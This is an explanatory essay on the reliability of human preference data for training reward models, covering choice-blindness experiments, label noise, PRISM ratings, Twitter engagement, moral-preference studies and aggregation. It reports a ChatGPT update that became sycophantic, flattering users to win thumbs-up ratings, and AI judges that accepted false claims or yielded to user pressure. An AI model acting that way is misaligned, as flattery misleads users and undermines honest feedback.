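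The published percentage is also doubtful. To imitate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The published figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 verdicts or 18.7%. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed a random half of the annotators. Some changes would be likely whichever half they removed, because nearly two thirds of the prompts were written to be borderline.

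The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who keeps only these annotators will therefore get a stricter reward model, so the filter does more than remove noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering makes reward models better.

### Steering people towards a chosen rule

A developer could instead change how people answer, so that their choices fit the formula the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a delivery van earns or loses points as it crosses a grid. They taught participants how many points each event was worth, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

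People can judge such routes by at least two rules. Partial return counts only the points the van has earned so far, while regret measures how far the route falls short of the best possible decisions. A route on which the van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can therefore be better than another route by partial return but worse by regret.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

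- They displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. Each group had about 40 people.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with practice and feedback. Each group had ten people.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

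They also repeated the training with new participants, who then judged routes in a different game, about a spaceship. The table shows the percentage of choices that followed each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| What changed | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
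| Training, then a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Question wording | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, but a developer can't do this in practice without already knowing what people value. Training also worked in the original game, but the trained groups were also asked a different question, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so the result combines the effects of training and wording. Wording alone moved choices about ten points towards partial return and did not move them towards regret. The ten-point shift is uncertain because the test treated several hundred choices as independent when they came from nine people in each group. In a version of the game with random events, new questions again did not move people significantly towards the intended rules.

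Steering people's choices could improve the measurement of their preferences, or it could create the preferences being measured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change only how people express their underlying values. They can partly check this because they know the true point values in the game. Reward models trained on the steered choices usually led to good play more often than those trained on the control group's choices. The main exception was training towards partial return in the original game, which the researchers attribute to missing kinds of route pairs in the data.

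However, people followed rules that they did not fully accept, so following a rule is poor evidence that they endorse it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), agreement with the rule they were taught averaged 4.2 among people trained on partial return and 6.3 among people trained on regret. In the spaceship game, people chose by partial return 86% of the time but rated their agreement with it at only 4.8.

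Asking about immediate outcomes also differs from asking what someone prefers. The researchers use the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a bad decision. Both judgements can be true, and a developer may want either. Steering annotators towards one improves measurement if the developer has good reasons for measuring it and keeps a record of the question. But if the developer trains people to follow a rule and then presents the results as what they preferred all along, the training has produced the answer. Chatbot answers have no true point values that would expose this mistake.

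### Swapping people's choices without telling them

If people construct their preferences, they might also fail to notice when someone replaces their choice. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

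In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to AI annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

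One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

Such responses make it hard to trust the reasons annotators give, but clear cases were a minority. AI raters, with some manual checking, traced 42 of the 200 explanations to the swapped answer and 69 to the answer the person had originally chosen. Another 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". The 69 are evidence that annotators often kept part of their original judgement, even though they did not report the swap.

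Some participants also noticed a swap without reporting it at the time. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked. Forgetting a choice doesn't mean that it was arbitrary. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls where either answer was easy to accept.

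Wu did not test whether people had constructed their preferences, which would have required showing them the original pairs again to see if they now favoured the answers they had been led to defend. Wu does cite earlier experiments in which swapping faces affected people's later choices and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Those experiments are better evidence for construction than the 91%. The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because annotation platforms record the choice before asking for a reason and don't swap the answers.

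The problem persisted when AI judges replaced people. Wu calmly told 15 language models, most of them now outdated, that they had chosen the opposite of their actual choice. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When a user instead pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### Why accuracy barely falls when labels are wrong

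Unstable choices put wrong labels into the training data, and a developer might expect a reward model's test accuracy to reveal them. The Bradley-Terry model explains why it may not. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then reverses a random share *s* of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = (1-s)p + s(1-p)$$

If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time (*p*) and 30% of their labels are flipped at random (*s*), then A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons (*p′*). The score difference falls from about 1.1 to 0.4, but A still scores higher. With enough data, the order of the scores stays the same at any random error rate below one half, and pairwise accuracy depends only on that order.

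Wu tested this on a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, keeping the test labels unchanged. These are the results for the smaller of two reward models:

| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Reversing about 16% of the labels, or 33% for the larger model, halved the average score difference between the better and worse answers. Smaller differences matter if a developer uses them to measure confidence or trains a chatbot to maximize the score. With half the labels reversed, the training data contained no information about preferences, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers did no better than picking at random. The model ranked answers partly by length, and its scores for the selected answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer would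 not have noticed the problem from those scores.

Wu found much more damage from reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences. Unstable choices probably cluster among these close calls, as the three-day retest suggests. But Wu reversed all of these labels, while people in the retest repeated even their slight preferences 59% of the time. Real instability should therefore do less harm than Wu found.

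Random errors preserve the order of the answers if the error rate is below one half, but a question that leads most annotators to favour A when they would otherwise favour B reverses it. Test accuracy may not fall if the developer uses the same question to collect the test labels.

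## Survey answers, ratings and clicks about the same content

Developers also learn what people want from settings pages, surveys and records of clicks. They often treat this evidence as interchangeable with ratings of particular answers, for example when a chatbot asks users to describe their ideal assistant and adapts its replies to the description. Researchers can test this assumption with PRISM, because its participants described their priorities before they rated any answers.

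### What people call important and what they rate highly

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. Each participant had used 0-to-100 sliders to show how important it was that an AI system be factual, helpful, safe, creative, well written, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four AI systems answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

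To infer what the ratings rewarded, the researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text and estimated how strongly each one went with a higher rating:

$$\text{rating} = \text{conversation baseline} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \text{system} + \text{position} + \text{error}$$

Here $x_k$ is how much of feature *k* an answer has, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that feature. With the conversation baseline, the model compares only answers that the same rater rated for the same message, so a generous rater doesn't distort the weights. The next two terms adjust for which AI system wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

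Seven of the features were stand-ins for the surveyed attributes, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. The other five, including length, were not in the survey. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Refusal language was associated with scores 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 on average. These are correlations, so people may have liked the longer answers for the extra information in them.

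If stated priorities carry over to ratings, someone who considers factuality unusually important should give more weight to the feature that stands in for it. Averaged over the seven attributes, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance raised the weight by only 0.09 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Poor stand-ins may explain this result, though. The density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer. So Chen and colleagues also measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the AI system that wrote the answer. With this measure, the average effect of stated importance rose to 0.93 points, still small next to the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Participants who cared most about factuality tended to favour systems that others found factual,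 and the effect disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong attributes.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in later conversations, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict that weight. To decide how long a chatbot's replies should be, asking users about length would probably work better than asking about their general values.

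### Why personal information barely improved predictions

A model with no information about the individual participant picked the higher-rated answer in 65.8% of pairs. Chen and colleagues then added different kinds of information to the model.

| What they added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular AI systems | +0.13 |
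| Stated priorities, linked to others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible model with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Only the gain from written feedback was statistically distinguishable from zero, and with 12 comparisons, even that gain could be due to chance.

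People differ in how much they favor longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Six conversations per person are too few to identify those participants. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. In simulations, real differences of this size produced correlations of at most about 0.04 with so little data. Inconsistent PRISM ratings also limit how well any model could do. The tiny gain is therefore better evidence about short histories than about whether a long record of someone's choices would help.

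### Posts that hold attention and posts people want

Social media companies have far longer records, but mostly of behaviour. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

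In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions and politics in it and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets.

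| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with its algorithm than with a feed of the newest tweets. Yet users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the newest tweets overall, and worse on politics. Engagement data was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted, especially on politics. The comparison is indirect, because Milli and colleagues didn't record what these 806 people clicked on. The question also named the tweet's author, so some answers may reflect opinions of the author more than of the tweet.

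In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answers to that question and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by people's answers may therefore have made the feed more biased toward their own side. There may also have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, since each person had only about 20 tweets and half were selected for engagement.

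Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to stay. This is some evidence against dismissing stated wishes, which economists often distrust because people may say what sounds good and then behave differently. If survey answers were only polite talk, they shouldn't help keep people on a site. Live experiments are a better test than re-ranking 20 tweets. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with weekly surveys, in which a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less.

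### A ChatGPT update that did well in tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of the cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

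For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores higher only when *w* is below one third. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would make training favour the flattering answer, even though neither signal had changed.

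Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that these users were also more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Complaints began almost immediately. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and began restoring an earlier version the following Monday.

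The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they relied on much the same evidence as the signal itself, including thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups will probably also earn more in an A/B test. The developer in the earlier example, who tested Monday's reward model on Monday's scores, made the same mistake.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It later added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. By August, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, though it still tracked how often people returned.

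When training GPT-5, released that month, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. If OpenAI used the same measure of sycophancy in these tests as in training, part of the improvement may be specific to that measure.

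### How much of the sycophancy came from the clicks

OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This describes a failure of transfer, since a user may sincerely enjoy one compliment and still not want an assistant that praises everything. The A/B testers judged the updated model's own replies and liked them, which makes it less likely that the reward signal had simply generalized badly to new kinds of reply.

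But the people who complained may not have been the people who clicked. OpenAI has published no data showing that the same users approved of replies at the time and thought worse of them later, so we can't tell from this episode how many people changed their minds.

The update's fresher data and its changes to how ChatGPT used memories of past conversations also contributed. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. This suggests that some causes predate the new thumbs signal. But the March version may have learned from thumbs feedback in another way, since OpenAI's first statement describes such feedback as a normal part of shaping its models.

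Models can learn sycophancy from careful comparisons too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. In votes on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in an Anthropic dataset labelled by paid workers playing the part of users, and only 1.5 points in a third dataset, Community Alignment. Some of this is harmless, since users are sometimes right and the answer that agrees with them is then better. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. If so, replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with slower comparisons by the same users would not eliminate it.

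### Could both answers be correct?

Procedure invariance applies only to equivalent measures of preference, and clicks and survey answers may measure different things. Someone can reply angrily to a tweet because it caught their attention and then say, without contradiction, that they want fewer like it. Similarly, a thumbs-up can accurately record that a reply was pleasant to read, while a considered answer a month later can accurately record whether the advice helped. On this view, both measurements are sound, and the mistake is to treat a prediction of one as a prediction of the other. The PRISM results give this view some support, since stated priorities looked almost unrelated to ratings until the researchers measured the attributes in a way closer to how people perceived them.

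Random carelessness can't explain why clicks would favour flattery if considered answers favoured candour. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know best what they wanted from their own question but have no incentive to judge the answers carefully. In their model, the less attentive a user is, the closer that user's choices come to coin tosses. Like randomly reversed labels, such choices weaken a majority without reversing it. Filtering out inattentive users would not remove a preference for flattery either, because attentive users can also enjoy compliments.

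The view that both answers are correct fits the evidence better, but it doesn't justify combining thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other signals in one reward. To combine them, a developer has to decide how much weight to give momentary pleasure relative to lasting usefulness, and measuring either more accurately won't settle that. Considered answers don't always favour candour, either. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and by late 2025 OpenAI was letting people choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

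## Moral choices about kidney patients and self-driving cars

Researchers have also fitted models of people's moral judgements so that a machine could act on them when lives are at stake. In studies of kidney transplants, the same people answered the same questions on several days. In a dispute about self-driving cars, researchers changed the options people could choose from.

### Two patients and one kidney

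There are too few donor kidneys for everyone who needs one, and some researchers want AI tools to help allocate them according to the moral views of doctors, patients or the public. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether those views are steady enough to learn from a single survey. They described two fictional patients at a time and asked which should get the only available kidney. These are an easy pair and a hard pair from their second study:

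| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Overweight | Morbidly obese | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of choices | 99.7% | 0.3% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Participants judged 60 pairs in each session and could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes swapped between left and right. The researchers measured response stability, the percentage of times a person chose the patient they favored in a repeated pair. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

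The results cover 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. On the easy pairs, average stability was at least 99%. On pairs that divided the participants, people gave the answer they chose less often about 10–14% of the time in the detailed results, although Boerstler and colleagues' abstract gives 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

This measure makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Average stability on the hard pair was 86.4%, but if everyone had been exactly that stable, any two of a person's answers would match only 76% of the time. The figure rises to roughly 80% because some people never changed their answers and others wavered constantly. That is still higher than the 68% in the three-day retest of AI answers.

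Accidental clicks explain little of the instability. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. They also took longer to give their less common answers. For the hard pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. To test whether the instability came from patients being nearly tied, Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and then calculated a priority score for every patient. Answers to the controversial pairs were less stable when the two scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores.

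Choices between patients with nearly equal scores would produce this pattern even if nobody's priorities changed, because under the Bradley-Terry model people choose each one about half the time. Boerstler and colleagues accept that some people may have been indifferent, but point out that the choice would still matter to the patients.

Hard pairs are also the most informative about a person's priorities, so a developer can't just leave them out. Some systems use a person's earlier answers to find the most informative next question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people whose preferences changed partway through such a survey. When the changes were drastic and there were many features, choosing questions this way worked no better than asking random ones, and sometimes worked worse, because the system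 still relied on answers from before the change.

### Comparing models from different days

Repeated pairs show only whether particular answers changed. To see whether a person's whole way of deciding changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two models made the same prediction in the second study.

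| Models compared | Matching predictions |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Different sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |

The simulated person always followed the same rule, so the missing 11 points come from having only 60 answers to fit each model. Agreement was another nine points lower for real people, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that they changed how they decided. But the simulated person's rule was a strict order of priorities, starting with time on the waiting list, which may be easier for a model to learn than a rule that weighs five features together. Agreement would also be lower if people answered close calls at random.

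Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with each other. This comparison probably understates the difference, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less estimation error than the single-session models.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart. Each patient had eight features. In one repeated pair, the first patient was childless and obese, did not drink and had no criminal record. The second had three children, a normal weight, two past serious crimes and a drink a day. The other four features were the same for both. For each of the six repeated pairs, people gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of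 the time on average, and they did so more often when the features favored different patients.

To measure model stability, the researchers fitted a model to each session's answers and had the models from two sessions predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs. They then corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

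Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Identical models score 1, and models that agree no more than chance score 0.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the rank correlation was only −0.12, so the time gap accounted for about 1% of the variation in ranks. The trend still suggests some real change, because the error from fitting a model to 60 answers should be no larger after a week than after two days. Part of the trend could come from differences between people, because the longest gaps come only from those who completed enough sessions.

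### Simpler rules or random answers

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. 147 were in the more stable half on both, and 153 were in the less stable half on both. The other 104 had more stable answers but less stable models, or the reverse.

The researchers also measured how many features each person relied on, using the entropy of the feature weights:

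$$H = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

The weight $w_k$ is feature *k*'s share of the total influence on the model's predictions. *H* is zero for someone who considers only one feature, and about 2.1 for someone who gives all eight equal weight. Among people with stable answers, *H* fell over the sessions and the most important feature gained influence. A participant who at first weighed children, drinking and life expectancy might later decide mostly on life expectancy.

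Interviews support the idea that people simplify these choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their decisions about kidney patients, and found that participants ignored some features to make the choice manageable. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements.

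The group that was unstable on both measures, by contrast, relied on many features throughout, and the weights on those features shifted a lot from session to session. This group also answered faster than people whose answers changed but whose models stayed stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have answered partly at random or treated each pair as a fresh problem. They also report that the group's "model shift" rose strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but this is weak evidence because the measure adds up all earlier changes and can never fall. Random answers would also produce different weights in each session, even if the person's priorities stayed the same.

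Simplification has two plausible explanations as well. After hundreds of choices, people may have worked out what matters most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they may have grown tired during sessions that averaged 22 minutes, in which case their earlier answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, which matters when a developer has to decide whether to follow people's changed answers.

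Asking people about their priorities may not settle it either. The people with the most stable answers gave importance ratings that differed most from the weights fitted to their choices, apparently because they rated as important some features they hardly used. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

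Unstable people were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a small language model trained on many people's answers, the gap was five points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. How the researchers grouped people may also have contributed, since someone whose choices don't fit a simple formula will tend to have unstable session models and be hard to predict.

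For people unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. This is better evidence of change, because a constant amount of random error in people's choices wouldn't cause it, though people becoming more careless in later sessions could.

### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each option kills a different group. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

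The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high social status. Some of these preferences conflict with German government guidelines from 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age.

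Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.25 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make such decisions. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, male athletes or dogs it involved. Then they estimated a set of weights, β, for each person:

$$P(X \text{ chosen over } Z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (X - Z)\big)$$

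Φ is an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, and it plays the same role as the curve in the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single set. In an emergency, the car would use these weights to score the possible outcomes and choose the one with the highest score.

With two options, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still not match the people they represent. Each person had made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate individual models and that some visitors may have answered without much thought. They expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. In a related project on distributing donated food,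 many participants made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90% of choices.

Averaging people's answers gives them a reason to exaggerate if they know a car will act on the result. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses two groups with different priorities that can report whatever weights they like. Whenever their strategies settle into a stable outcome, the majority gets its way in every case. Visitors to a website have little reason to exaggerate, so their answers might change if real cars acted on them.

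### When people can choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether leaving out this option affected people's answers. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally.

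87.7% of people favoured saving women when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so differences between its visitors and these participants probably don't explain the shift towards equal treatment.

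In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be an equally accurate description of the third option. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording probably affected the size of the result. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law.

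The reply also describes unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 people used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and could leave a slider in the middle to express equality. Their answers confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, where the earlier choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common answer was equality. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but wanted to treat everyone equally on the sliders.

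The sliders are a weaker test than they might seem from the number of users. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the accidents they had just judged, which could have anchored their answer. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but people can move a slider and still stop too close to where it started. This bias would make the slider settings match the earlier choices, so the mismatch on status is more convincing than the match on age.

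It therefore remains unclear whether people want self-driving cars to consider age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most people who answered with a slider favoured the young. In a third study, 89.9% of people chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features, including age, gender and status. These personal features were bundled together, so someone who wanted to save children might have rejected the second car because it also favoured the rich.

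### Changing the day or changing the options

The kidney studies varied only the occasion and the order on the screen. Most answers stayed the same, and more data would average out random changes, though not a gradual change in someone's priorities. In the dispute about cars, the available options changed what most people chose, so another million forced choices between men and women would only make the 87.7% figure more precise.

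The two answers about gender need not contradict each other. Someone may think cars should ignore gender and still choose to save women if they have to pick. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give saving women a score about 2.0 higher than saving men, even if nearly everyone's preference was very slight.

The model by Noothigattu and colleagues could in principle represent equal treatment by giving men and women the same weights. As Awad and colleagues point out, visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, and if everyone had done so, the data would have shown no preference about age. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people who want a trait ignored don't reliably ignore it when they choose. When a question mentions only gender, people also have nothing else to base a choice on, though they could perhaps choose at random.

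Participants in the kidney studies also had to pick one of the two patients. Some of those who changed their answers might have said that both patients had an equal claim, if that had been an option. Some people whose answers never changed might have said so too, if they always broke the tie the same way.

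## Reward models used on tasks and tastes outside their training data

A reward model can misjudge answers in a new setting even when nobody's preferences have changed. One cause is hidden context, which is information missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was, which instructions they followed or what day it was. The model then combines judgements from different contexts into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the rule it uses to do this.

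### How mixed contexts become one ranking

Suppose annotators compare three answers. In 60% of contexts they prefer A to B and B to C. In the other 40% they prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins both of its pairings, but B has the highest average win rate because it always beats C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by this average, so it scores B above A. The average win rate is a form of a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair.

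This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates. In this example, the best fit puts B about 0.31 above A. The model therefore predicts that annotators will choose B over A 58% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time, and more data would not correct this error.

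If the developer leaves out C, the same annotators' judgements put A first. Including C, an irrelevant third answer, reverses the order of A and B even though nobody has changed their mind about them. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the average depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison. In this example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore rank A and B differently just because one developer's AI system produces C more often.

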